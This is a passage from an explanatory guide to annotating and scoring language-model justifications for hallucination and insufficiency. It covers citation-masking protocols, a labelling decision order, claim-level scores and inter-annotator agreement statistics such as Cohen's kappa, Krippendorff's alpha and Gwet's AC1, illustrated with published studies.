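To see how often unsupported steps were false, Jacovi and colleagues inspected 40 of them, ten from each source dataset. They found that 19 were false and 21 were true. The reasons why annotators had found no support for the true ones were:

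| Reason | Steps |
|---|---|
| The paragraphs were relevant, but the step needed further reasoning or background knowledge. | 13 |
| The paragraphs were irrelevant. | 6 |
| The paragraphs supported only one of two claims in the step. | 1 |
| The step was too vague out of context ("Brown" for the basketball player Jaylen Brown). | 1 |

The researchers estimate that imperfect retrieval accounts for roughly half of the unsupported labels. Their breakdown suggests that the rule on background knowledge mattered at least as much, since most of the true steps had relevant paragraphs. In one case, the evidence supported the claim that Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery only if the reader knew what "ACM" stands for. A computer scientist might not notice the gap. A codebook should therefore include examples of which abbreviations, definitions and everyday facts annotators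 may supply themselves.

### Hiding a citation and asking readers to restore it

Annotators who can see a citation may look for reasons to accept it. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) avoid this by hiding the citation and asking people to work out where it belongs. They took 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of political fact-checks with numbered evidence passages. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 received each claim, its verdict and a selection of the passages, and wrote an explanation with citations.

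The researchers chose one cited passage at random for each claim and removed its number from the explanation. Annotators then read the passage and marked every sentence that should cite it, which could be several sentences or none.

If P is the set of sentences an annotator marks and C is the set that originally had the citation, the scores are:

- Precision = |P ∩ C| / |P|, the share of marked sentences that had the citation.
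- Recall = |P ∩ C| / |C|, the share of sentences with the citation that the annotator found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

One explanation dealt with a rumour that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The hidden passage said that Facebook does not make donations based on shares. In the published illustration, the annotator marks the sentence that had cited this passage and a later sentence about scams, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

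Five annotators worked on each claim, and 68 took part in the final round. To qualify, they had to pass control questions. The researchers had removed the right sentence from some of these questions, which caught people who always marked something. In the final round, the researchers also excluded anyone who got fewer than 70% of a new set of control questions right.

| Model | F1, passages selected by people | F1, passages selected by the model |
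|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The best explanations had many citations that readers would not have put in the same place. One possible reason is that the prompt required the models to use every passage they were given, which could lead them to cite a passage where it did not fit.

Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4 do the annotators' task for every passage. By its annotations, 31% of GPT-4's explanations were fully attributed when people had selected the passages, and 9% when GPT-4 had. The threshold for full attribution was an F1 of 0.6, which the Facebook example would reach despite its extra sentence. The researchers conclude that passages selected by people lead to better explanations, but this conclusion depends on the model annotators' results. The human annotators scored GPT-4's explanations higher when GPT-4 had selected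 the passages.

Citation masking lets annotators read each sentence in context, so nobody has to rewrite it to make sense alone, as the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues requires. But it tests whether a citation is in the right place, which is a weaker condition than whether the cited passage supports the whole sentence. If a model cited the bridge passage for "A 1986 ministry inspection found cracks in the north pier", most annotators would restore the citation because the passage mentions cracks, and the score would be perfect even though the model invented the inspection. A correct citation can also score low if two passages contain nearly the same information. The method is therefore useful for finding misplaced citations, but it cannot replace checking each claim.

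### A decision order for the three labels

The following sequence of steps combines these protocols with the earlier definitions. Before annotators begin, the codebook should specify what counts as the evidence, what background knowledge they may use and who the intended reader is.

1. Read the question, answer and justification without the evidence, and note what each pronoun refers to. If there is no justification or it makes no sense, record that and stop.
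2. Split the justification into claims and keep every name, number, date and qualifier. Set aside guesses and outside knowledge that the model clearly marks as such.
3. Read the evidence and label each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. Then reread the justification as a whole. If the claims together create a false impression, treat that impression as another unsupported claim.
4. If any claim is contradicted or unsupported, label the justification **hallucinated** and stop.
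5. Otherwise, suppose that all the claims are true and ask whether they establish the answer. If they do, label the justification **correct**. If they don't, label it **insufficient**.

Annotators should quote the evidence behind each decision where they can, because a reviewer can check a quotation in seconds. In *VeriTrail*, annotators filled in a file with one row per claim and columns for the label, any uncertainty, quotations and comments. To mark part of a claim as refuted, they had to provide the evidence that refuted it.

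The codebook also needs a rule for claims that seem to fit two labels equally well. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to prefer "contradicted" to every other label, and "not mentioned" to "supported". This rule is easy to follow, but it lets doubt about one claim decide the label for the whole answer. If annotators can record uncertainty in a separate column, the project can send such claims to another annotator before labelling the answer.

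Information that is not about the justification belongs in separate fields. Chen and colleagues use one checkbox for questions that the article cannot answer and another for answers in which the model declined to respond. If the article does not say who paid for the bridge repairs and the model answers "The council", the annotator ticks the first box and still checks the justification. Separate fields can also record whether the answer is right, whether the evidence conflicts with itself and whether a citation points to the wrong document.

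### When a justification has both faults

The justification that cites the invented ministry inspection fails the tests for both support and sufficiency. Annotators following the decision order label it only as hallucinated, because they stop at the fourth step. The rules could instead have them record both faults, as the study of controversial topics did with hallucinations and omissions.

There are good reasons to record both faults. A developer who sees only "hallucinated" does not learn that the justification also omits the reason for the closure. A single label can also make progress look like a new problem. Suppose 30 of 100 justifications are hallucinated, 20 of those also lack a necessary reason, and another 10 are only insufficient. If the developer stops the model from inventing claims and nothing else changes, the number labelled insufficient rises from 10 to 30, even though the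 same 30 justifications lacked a necessary reason before.

The single label is still the better default. A reader can notice a missing reason by reading the justification alone, but has to check the evidence to find an invented one, so hallucination is the more urgent fault to report. The rule also saves work, since annotators don't have to judge whether a justification is sufficient once they have found a hallucination in it. The low agreement on completeness in the study by Hüsünbeyi and colleagues suggests that this judgment is difficult.

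A second label would also be ambiguous. For example, the ministry notice is invented in the justification "It was closed to lorries in 1987. A ministry notice gave cracks in the north pier as the reason." If the annotator assumes that both claims are true, the justification establishes the answer and is sufficient. If the annotator first deletes the invented notice, only the date is left, and the justification is insufficient because the reason is missing. The first reading follows the definition of sufficiency, but a developer who wants to repair the justification needs the second. Unless the coding rules say which reading to use, counts of the second label will be hard to interpret.

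If a developer needs to know how many hallucinated justifications could be fixed by deletion alone, the project can add a follow-up question for a sample of them: "If you delete the unsupported claims, do the remaining ones establish the answer?" Asking this separately keeps the main label simple.

### From claim labels to scores

If a justification has five claims and the evidence supports four of them, its claim support is 80%, but its label is still "hallucinated". Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so reporting only one can mislead.

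The difference grows with length. If each of n claims has the same chance p of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that a justification contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%:

| Claims in the justification | Chance of at least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 72% |

To keep the chance for a ten-claim justification down to 5%, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.5%.

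Errors are rarely independent, because a model that misreads a passage may get several claims wrong at once. With ten claims per justification and 5% of all claims unsupported, the share of hallucinated justifications could range from 5%, if the errors all fall in the same few justifications, to 50%, if no two fall in the same one. The REVEAL figures are close to what independence would predict. REVEAL's chains have about two attribution steps each, and 43.8% of those steps are fully attributable, so about 81% of chains should have at least one step that is not fully attributable, compared with the actual 77.3%.

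Annotators' mistakes add up in the same way. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of supported claims, they will label about 40% of flawless ten-claim justifications as hallucinated. Checking every rejected claim a second time would remove many of these errors with modest extra work.

Claim support depends on how annotators split the text. "It was closed to lorries in 1987 after a ministry inspection found cracks in the north pier" scores 50% as two claims, one about the closure and one about the inspection. If annotators list the closure, the year, the cracks and the inspection separately, it scores 75%. A model can also raise its score by adding true but useless claims. Adding five to the justification with 80% support would raise it to 90% without removing the invented claim. Reports should therefore give claim support, the share of hallucinated justifications and the average number of claims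 together.

Thakur and colleagues use two scores that also take citations into account. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The total of these weights is then divided in two ways:

- Weighted precision = total weight / number of citations judged.
- Weighted recall = total weight / number of sentences in the answer.

In their example, an answer has three sentences. A cited passage partly supports the first, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. The sentence without a citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged.

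Precision is meant to penalise unnecessary citations, and recall to penalise missing ones. However, systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the assessors had time to judge only the first. A good first citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones would get full marks. A sentence that needs two passages to support it would be rated as partially supported at most, even if the model cited both. When every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical.

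The scores also have the same weakness as the partial label, because a sentence gets half a mark whether its unsupported part appears in another document or is invented.

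## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two people can follow the same codebook and still label a justification differently. To find out how often this happens, a project has at least two annotators label the same justifications separately and then compares their labels. If the labels often differ, either some annotators are making mistakes or the codebook does not suit the material.

Comparing annotators' labels only works if the annotators don't influence each other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, summarise the standard advice from content analysis, which is to have three or more annotators work independently, following written instructions fixed in advance. A project should therefore calculate agreement before adjudication, when annotators settle their differences, because agreement after discussion reflects their ability to compromise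 rather than how clearly the codebook guides them.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 justifications. In this invented table, the rows give A's labels and the columns give B's.

| | B: correct | B: insufficient | B: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| A: insufficient | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| A: hallucinated | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
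| Total | 58 | 22 | 20 | 100 |

The annotators agree on the 50 + 10 + 14 = 74 justifications on the diagonal, so percentage agreement is 74%.

Annotators would sometimes agree even if none of them read the justifications. Two annotators who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, or a third of the time with three labels. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, exactly the percentage expected by chance.

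Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, divided by the most they could have achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Expected agreement, Aₑ, is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A calls 60% of justifications correct and B calls 58% correct, so both would choose "correct" for 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of them. The same calculation gives 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% for "insufficient" and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% for "hallucinated", so Aₑ is 43.2%. With observed agreement of 0.74, kappa is (0.74 − 0.432) / (1 − 0.432) = 0.54, which means the annotators achieved a little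 over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

### Agreement on each label

A single coefficient can hide a label that annotators apply inconsistently. To check for this, a researcher can collapse the table to one label against the other two and recalculate kappa. For "hallucinated", both annotators choose the label 14 times and neither chooses it 74 times, so they agree 88% of the time.

| Comparison | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
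|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against the rest | 82% | 51.6% | 0.63 |
| Insufficient against the rest | 78% | 66.8% | 0.34 |
| Hallucinated against the rest | 88% | 68.0% | 0.63 |

Of the 26 disagreements, 22 involve the label "insufficient". At least one annotator chose it for 32 justifications, but both chose it for only 10. The annotators agreed on 64 of the 68 justifications that neither called insufficient, for a kappa of 0.84. Leaving out the other 32 inflates this figure because it removes many of the hard cases, but the result still suggests that A and B rarely confuse a correct justification with a hallucinated one.

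The 22 disagreements have two causes. In 14 of them, one annotator chose "correct" and the other "insufficient", so they differed over how much a justification must include. A clearer description of the intended reader could help with these. In the other 8, one chose "insufficient" and the other "hallucinated", so they differed over whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, a model might write "It was closed to lorries after an inspection." An annotator who thinks that "cracks were found" implies an inspection will accept the claim but choose "insufficient" because the reason for the closure is missing. A stricter annotator will consider the inspection invented and choose "hallucinated". The codebook needs a better rule on inference for these cases.

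Artstein and Poesio warn that merging labels after annotation is not equivalent to running a study with fewer labels from the start. If a project merged "correct" and "insufficient" and reported only the kappa of 0.63 for hallucinations, that figure might differ from the agreement in a two-label study, because annotators without the "insufficient" option might have called some of those justifications hallucinated.

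### Whether the three labels are ordered

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa, which Cohen (1968) introduced in *Weighted kappa*, gives partial credit for less serious disagreements. Each pair of labels has a distance, from 0 for identical labels to 1 for the most serious disagreement. Weighted kappa is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average distance between the annotators' labels and Dₑ is the average distance expected by chance.

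The usual weights assume that the labels form a scale. If "insufficient" lies halfway between "correct" and "hallucinated", it is 0.5 from each, and those two labels are 1 apart. In the worked table, Dₒ is then 0.15 and Dₑ is 0.402, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.63. Squaring the distances, another common choice, raises it to 0.70. The annotators' labels are the same, and the coefficient rises from 0.54 only because most disagreements now count for less.

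The definitions do not place "insufficient" between "correct" and "hallucinated". They use two separate conditions, support and sufficiency, and a justification can fail either one alone. For example, changing 1987 to 1978 turns a correct justification into a hallucinated one without first making it insufficient. Ranking the labels from correct to insufficient to hallucinated can still be defended on the grounds that an invented claim usually does more harm than a missing one.

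Weights can also reflect harm without assuming that the labels form a scale. A project might set the distance between "hallucinated" and either other label at 1, because missing a hallucination is serious, and the distance between "correct" and "insufficient" at 0.5. Weighted kappa is then 0.57. All of these weights are defensible, so a project should choose them before it sees the labels and report the unweighted coefficient as well. Artstein and Poesio, in an experiment on marking what a word in a dialogue refers to, obtained coefficients from 0.122 to 0.998 from the same annotations by measuring distance in different ways.

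### More than two annotators

With three or more annotators, some may agree on a justification while others do not. Fleiss' kappa therefore counts agreeing pairs. If c annotators label a justification and nₖ of them choose label k, its agreement is:

Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

If two of three annotators choose "hallucinated" and the third chooses "insufficient", one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so the agreement for that justification is 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these values over all justifications, and it goes into the same formula as before.

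Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from each annotator's own mix of labels, while Fleiss' kappa pools the labels from all annotators. With two annotators, the pooled version is called Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a project wants to know whether other people could reproduce its labels, because systematic differences between annotators then count fully against the codebook. In practice, the choice rarely matters much, and it matters less as the number of annotators grows.

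Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it measures disagreement: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It works with any number of annotators and accepts missing labels, which makes it convenient for large projects where each annotator sees only some of the justifications. It can also count some disagreements as more serious than others. When all disagreements count equally, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size.

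The worked table gives these values. AC1, in the last row, is an alternative for data where one label is much more common than the others.

| Measure | Typical use | Worked table |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A first look, or alongside a coefficient | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who label everything | 0.54 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, with equal numbers of labels per item | 0.54 |
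| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, or weighted distances | 0.54 |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators and ordered labels | 0.63 with equal steps |
| Gwet's AC1 | Very uneven labels | 0.64 |

### When one label is rare

Now suppose the model is much better and almost every justification is correct. Both annotators call the same 94 of 100 justifications correct. Each also calls three hallucinated, with no overlap. Agreement is 94%. Each annotator uses "correct" 97% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.18%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03.

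Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. It occurs because, when one label is rare, kappa depends almost entirely on whether the annotators apply that label to the same items. In the next table, each annotator always labels three items as hallucinated, and only the number of those items they share varies.

| Justifications both call hallucinated | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
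|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When hallucinated labels are rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's hallucinated labels that the other also chose. Artstein and Poesio derive this result for rare labels in general. They defend the low values because reliability requires annotators to tell the labels apart, and someone who marks every justification as correct will agree with a colleague most of the time without doing so.

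*Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same numbers for real annotations. Twelve graduate students listened to audio clips and checked model-written reasoning about them, with two people judging each of 96 pairs of reasoning traces. The annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether the reasoning was logically coherent and plausible, but kappa was −0.03. They had accepted between 95% and 99% of the traces, depending on the type.

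Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the uneven distribution of labels and rely on percentage agreement instead. This is reasonable for showing that annotators found most of the reasoning valid. But if each annotator accepts 97% of traces, chance alone produces about 94% agreement, so the result is not evidence that they could identify the same invalid traces.

### The argument over AC1

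Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every label as a possible guess, whereas annotators usually guess only on hard items. Gwet's AC1 coefficient estimates chance agreement as the probability that at least one annotator guesses, multiplied by the probability that the labels match when that happens.

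For two labels, Gwet sets the probability of a match at 1/2. The amount of guessing is harder to estimate because nobody records it. Gwet infers it from the mix of labels. People who guess between two labels should use each about half the time, so a very uneven mix suggests little guessing. If p is the average share of one label, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. This gives:

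Aₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

With q labels, the formula becomes Aₑ = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1). AC1 then uses the same correction as kappa. In the rare-label example, p is 0.03 and Aₑ is 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.94.

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated annotators who label items correctly except when they guess. When 95% of the items belonged to one category, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 60%, while AC1 was never off by more than about 2%. The simulation is a fair test only if real annotators behave this way, and it leaves out annotators who are confident and wrong.

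In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), over 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers combined their ratings into 384 sessions of 100 pairs. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how much of the agreement was due to chance. Reliability measured this way was 0.55 when the categories were evenly split and 0.56 when the split was 99 to 1. Average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while AC1 changed only from 0.59 to 0.62. Across all sessions, percentage agreement tracked the measured reliability best but overestimated it by 13 points on average. AC1 came closest to the actual values.

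*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a broader comparison covering hundreds of thousands of possible tables, also favoured AC1 for uneven labels. However, its benchmark was another coefficient, the G index, which always sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels. Coefficients that behave like G will therefore do well in that comparison.

The main objection to AC1 is that an uneven mix of labels does not prove that annotators were careful. Suppose two people each label three of the 100 justifications as hallucinated at random, without reading any. They will agree on about 94% of the 100, and their AC1 will be about 0.94, while their kappa will be about zero. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5. At 94% agreement, AC1 therefore cannot fall below 0.88, even if the annotators never agree that a justification is hallucinated.

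The experiment with the bars does not answer this objection, because its measure of reliability counts agreement on the common category as much as agreement on the rare one. AC1 is suitable for estimating how often two annotators would give a typical justification the same label. If the annotators' job is to find hallucinations, researchers need to know whether they find the same ones, and a kappa near zero is a useful warning that they may not. In either case, readers learn more from the full table of labels than from one coefficient.

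A larger or better chosen sample would help more than a different coefficient. Krippendorff advises sampling enough justifications that chance alone would produce at least five agreements on each category. If each annotator uses a label 20% of the time, that takes 5 / 0.2² = 125 justifications, slightly more than the worked table has. At 3%, it takes over 5,500. Few projects can annotate that many, but a project can add justifications that a quick check has flagged as suspicious. The resulting coefficient applies to the enriched sample, so the project should report how it chose the justifications.

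### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 justifications is an estimate, and another 100 would give a somewhat different value. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected earlier formulas that tended to exaggerate this uncertainty. By their formula, the worked table's kappa has a standard error of 0.073. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.40 to 0.69. Halving its width would take about four times as many justifications.

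The results for single labels are even less certain. The interval is 0.12 to 0.56 for "insufficient" against the rest and 0.43 to 0.82 for "hallucinated" against the rest. Because these intervals overlap, the seemingly lower agreement on "insufficient" is a good reason to look at the disagreements but not firm proof that annotators agree less on that label.

The formula is also unreliable for small samples with a rare label. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items, 95% of them in one category, the estimated variance of kappa averaged about a fifth of the actual variance. With 100 items, the two nearly matched. Bootstrapping is an alternative. A program repeatedly draws a new sample from the labelled justifications, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient each time. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping for alpha.

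Some papers report instead that agreement is significantly better than chance. Cohen called this trivial, since anyone who relies on the labels needs agreement to be far better than chance.

### Verbal scales

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Agreement is "poor" at 0 or below, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but considered them a useful guide.

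The worked table's kappa of 0.54 is "moderate", but its confidence interval runs from the top of "fair" well into "substantial". Researchers in content analysis have often used stricter thresholds, requiring 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, so they would reject the same result. Artstein and Poesio prefer 0.8 if a project must have a threshold, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose and mention useful datasets with values of only about 0.7.

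The scale's descriptive terms are also misleading for other coefficients. AC1 for the worked table is 0.64, so switching to AC1 would change the description from "moderate" to "substantial" even though the annotators' labels are the same. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the scale for AC1.

### Agreement on the wrong label

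Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 52% of the time on the hardest items, including about 19% of the time on a wrong answer, so more than a third of their agreement was on errors. The researchers could detect these errors because they knew the lengths of the bars being judged, but a project that labels justifications usually has no such answer key.

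A faulty codebook can lead annotators to agree systematically on wrong labels. If its rules cover support but not sufficiency, annotators can agree closely while accepting every insufficient justification. Annotators who share background knowledge may also fill the same gap in a justification without noticing, so their agreement hides the gap.

A project needs an outside check to find errors that its annotators share. It can mix in justifications with planted faults, such as an invented inspection or a deleted reason, and count how many the annotators catch. It can also have someone with a different background review a sample of the labels everyone agreed on, since adjudicators normally look only at disagreements.

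## How far annotators agree, and where they differ

Published agreement on labels like these ranges from almost none to almost perfect. Much of this range arises because projects ask their annotators to do different things, so an agreement coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the unit being labelled and the labels used.

In *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Allen, Polat and Groth (2024) calculated agreement for SHROOM, a contest in detecting hallucinations in short model outputs such as definitions, paraphrases and translations. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), native speakers compared sentences with edited copies that might contain a hallucination. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) sorted the errors in ChatGPT's explanations of short programs. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*,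 Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check a model's reasons for rating the severity of a person's post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The table lists their results with those of projects described earlier, roughly from highest to lowest agreement.

| Study | Task | Unit | Labels | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026*, HalluScore data | Check answers to Arabic questions against verified answers | Answer | Hallucinated or not | 2 | κ 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model |
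| *Halluscoring 2026*, HalluTruthQA data | Same | Answer | Hallucinated or not; broad type; fine type | 2 trained research assistants | κ 0.92; 0.86; 0.80 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Check general-knowledge answers, starting from a short reference | Answer | Hallucinated or not | 2 | κ 0.81 |
| *HalluVerse25* | Compare a sentence with an edited copy | Sentence pair | Type of hallucination, or none | 2 native speakers per language | κ 0.72 to 0.81 |
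| Study of controversial topics | Compare a response with a list of arguments | Response | Hallucination or not; omission or not | 10 hired annotators, 5 per response | α 0.60; 0.73 |
| Kaliosis and colleagues | Check a model's reasons against an interview | Claim | Supported or not; inference correct or not; severity too low, right or too high | 3 trained students | α 0.42; 0.58; 0.04 |
| Lehtinen and colleagues | Find the decisive error in a wrong answer about a program | Answer with explanation | 10 error codes | 2 researchers | κ 0.50 |
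| Jacovi and colleagues (REVEAL) | Check reasoning against Wikipedia and earlier steps | Step | 4 attribution labels; logic correct or not | 5 per step, from a pool of 13 | α 0.49; 0.46 |
| Chen and colleagues (TRIVIA+) | Check answers against long articles | Answer | 4 sentence labels, combined into supported or unfaithful | 3 votes per case | Fleiss' κ 0.46 |
| Allen and colleagues (SHROOM) | Check short outputs | Output | Hallucinated or not | 5 crowd workers per output, from about 200 | Fleiss' κ 0.37 |

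These figures cannot be used to rank the annotators by skill. The choice between kappa and alpha affects them little, but the mix of labels can affect them a great deal. Valjakka and colleagues' main annotator found hallucinations in 38% to 51% of answers, depending on the model, so neither label was rare enough to lower kappa. In the PTSD study, one label was very rare.

Projects also choose their material differently. Chen and colleagues looked for answers that were likely to be wrong, which gave them many difficult cases. Some projects exclude difficult labels before they calculate agreement. *VeriTrail*, for example, left out every "I don't understand the claim" label.

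### What seems to raise agreement

Agreement coefficients are highest when the answers are short, annotators have a reference answer, and there are only two labels. For example, one question in the HalluScore data is what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945, but according to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus. An annotator who has the verified answer can immediately see that the model's answer rests on a false premise.

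These features alone do not ensure high agreement. SHROOM also has short outputs, two labels and an example of an acceptable output for each item, yet its kappa is the lowest of the two-label studies in the table. In one item, the acceptable definition of "inundate" is "To cover with large amounts of water; to flood", and the model wrote "To fill with water". Annotators cannot decide whether that is a hallucination by checking a date or name. The crowd workers also labelled only about 20 items each, so they had little time to develop a common standard.

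Comparisons within a project are better evidence, because the annotators and the material stay the same. On the HalluTruthQA data, kappa fell from 0.92 for "hallucinated or not" to 0.80 for fine types of hallucination. For *FaithBench*, alpha was 0.68 when the researchers left out the "questionable" label and compared unwanted hallucinations with everything milder. It was 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category. Niu and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages. Two people can agree that a response about the bridge is hallucinated while one marks "1986" and the other marks "a 1986 ministry inspection".

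The rules for borderline cases probably affect agreement too. In the *HalluScore* (2026) protocol, annotators choose "no hallucination" for cautious answers. They also choose it for otherwise acceptable answers with some inaccurate information, and copy out the inaccurate words separately. These rules settle many cases that people might dispute, but they make the label less useful for justifications, because some answers with invented details are still labelled "no hallucination".

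Agreement on omissions varied between studies. In the study of controversial topics, annotators checked a list of arguments for any that the response had left out completely, and alpha was higher for omissions than for hallucinations. Agreement on completeness was far lower for Hüsünbeyi and colleagues, whose annotators had to decide for themselves what was important. A project that wants consistent labels for insufficiency could therefore list what a sufficient answer to each question must contain (for the bridge question, only the cracks) before annotation starts.

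### Reasons for a PTSD severity rating

In the PTSD study, Llama-3.1-70B estimated the severity of PTSD in people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center, and explained each estimate. Annotators checked the model's stated reasons against transcripts of the responders' self-recorded interviews, which is close to labelling justifications.

Kaliosis and colleagues took the explanations for 50 transcripts and split them into 359 claims. Three trained students then answered these questions about every claim:

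- Is it grounded in the person's words? The options were "directly mentioned", "inferred", "not supported" and "not applicable".
- Is the model's inference correct?
- Supposing that the inference is correct, does the model put the severity too low, too high or about right?

| Question | Average agreement between pairs | Alpha | Fault found by a majority | Fault found by at least one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
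| Grounding | 94.8% | 0.424 | 3.6% of claims | 9.2% of claims |
| Inference | 90.9% | 0.575 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| Severity | Not reported | 0.038 | Dropped | Dropped |

For grounding, the researchers calculated agreement after merging "directly mentioned" with "inferred". Percentage agreement is higher for grounding than for inference, but alpha is lower because unsupported claims were rare. The published figures imply that 33 claims received at least one "unsupported" label. All three annotators gave that label to only 5 of them, two gave it to 8, and a single annotator gave it to the other 20. For incorrect inferences, all three agreed on roughly 19 of 68.

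The rule for combining votes therefore matters more than one might expect from the 94.8% agreement. A majority vote gives 13 unsupported claims, and counting every objection gives 33. Because one unsupported claim makes a justification hallucinated, up to 13 of the 50 justifications could be hallucinated under the first rule and up to 33 under the second.

Annotators' agreement on severity was close to chance. Kaliosis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging severity from one claim at a time, and they dropped the question from their analysis. That was sensible, since labels this inconsistent are very weak evidence about the model. But the model was estimating severity, and of the three questions, this one came closest to testing whether the reasons were enough to justify the rating. The remaining results cover support and inference, so they don't show whether the claims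 were sufficient.

In another part of the study, two clinical psychology graduate students agreed closely about severity when they rated 187 whole transcripts. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect, was 0.96. They had practised on 70 interviews, seeing the person's self-reported score after each rating, and they discussed discrepancies after every 50 transcripts. Both their training and their use of whole transcripts differed from the claim-level task, so either could explain the gap in agreement.

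Even those ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 with the self-reported scores. Self-reports are an imperfect measure of PTSD, but two raters can apply nearly the same standard and still be far from the scores they are trying to predict.

### What divides annotators

Jacovi and colleagues studied disagreement more closely than most projects do. They counted a step as low-agreement if no more than two of its five annotators chose the same label, for example if two called it partly supported, two called it contradicted and one called it fully supported. They inspected 199 low-agreement attribution steps and 52 low-agreement logic steps, along with the annotators' written reasons, and assigned each step one or more likely causes of the disagreement.

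| Likely cause | Attribution steps | Logic steps | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge or everyday inference | 25.6% | 15.4% | Is an animal that has prey a "predator"? |
| Definition of the labels | 23.6% | – | Is the step partly supported or unsupported? |
| Too little hedging | 13.1% | – | The step gives an approximate figure as if it were exact. |
| Specialised knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% | The step depends on the rules of a sport. |
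| Unclear reference or standard | 12.6% | 30.8% | Does "Westworld" mean the film or the television series? |
| Averages and ranges | 10.1% | – | The step picks one figure from a range in the evidence. |
| Different time frames | 9.5% | 1.9% | The step says Maradona "is" a player; the evidence says "former". |
| Calculation or units | – | 42.3% | The arithmetic or conversion is hard to check. |
| Faulty inference in an earlier step | 0.5% | 28.8% | Annotators struggle to judge the current step separately. |
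| Dispute over relevance | – | 23.1% | The step is only loosely connected to the question. |

The causes are the researchers' interpretation, and the percentages for logic come from only 52 steps. Some of the calculation problems probably arise from the choice of questions, since a quarter of the questions asked for numerical estimates.

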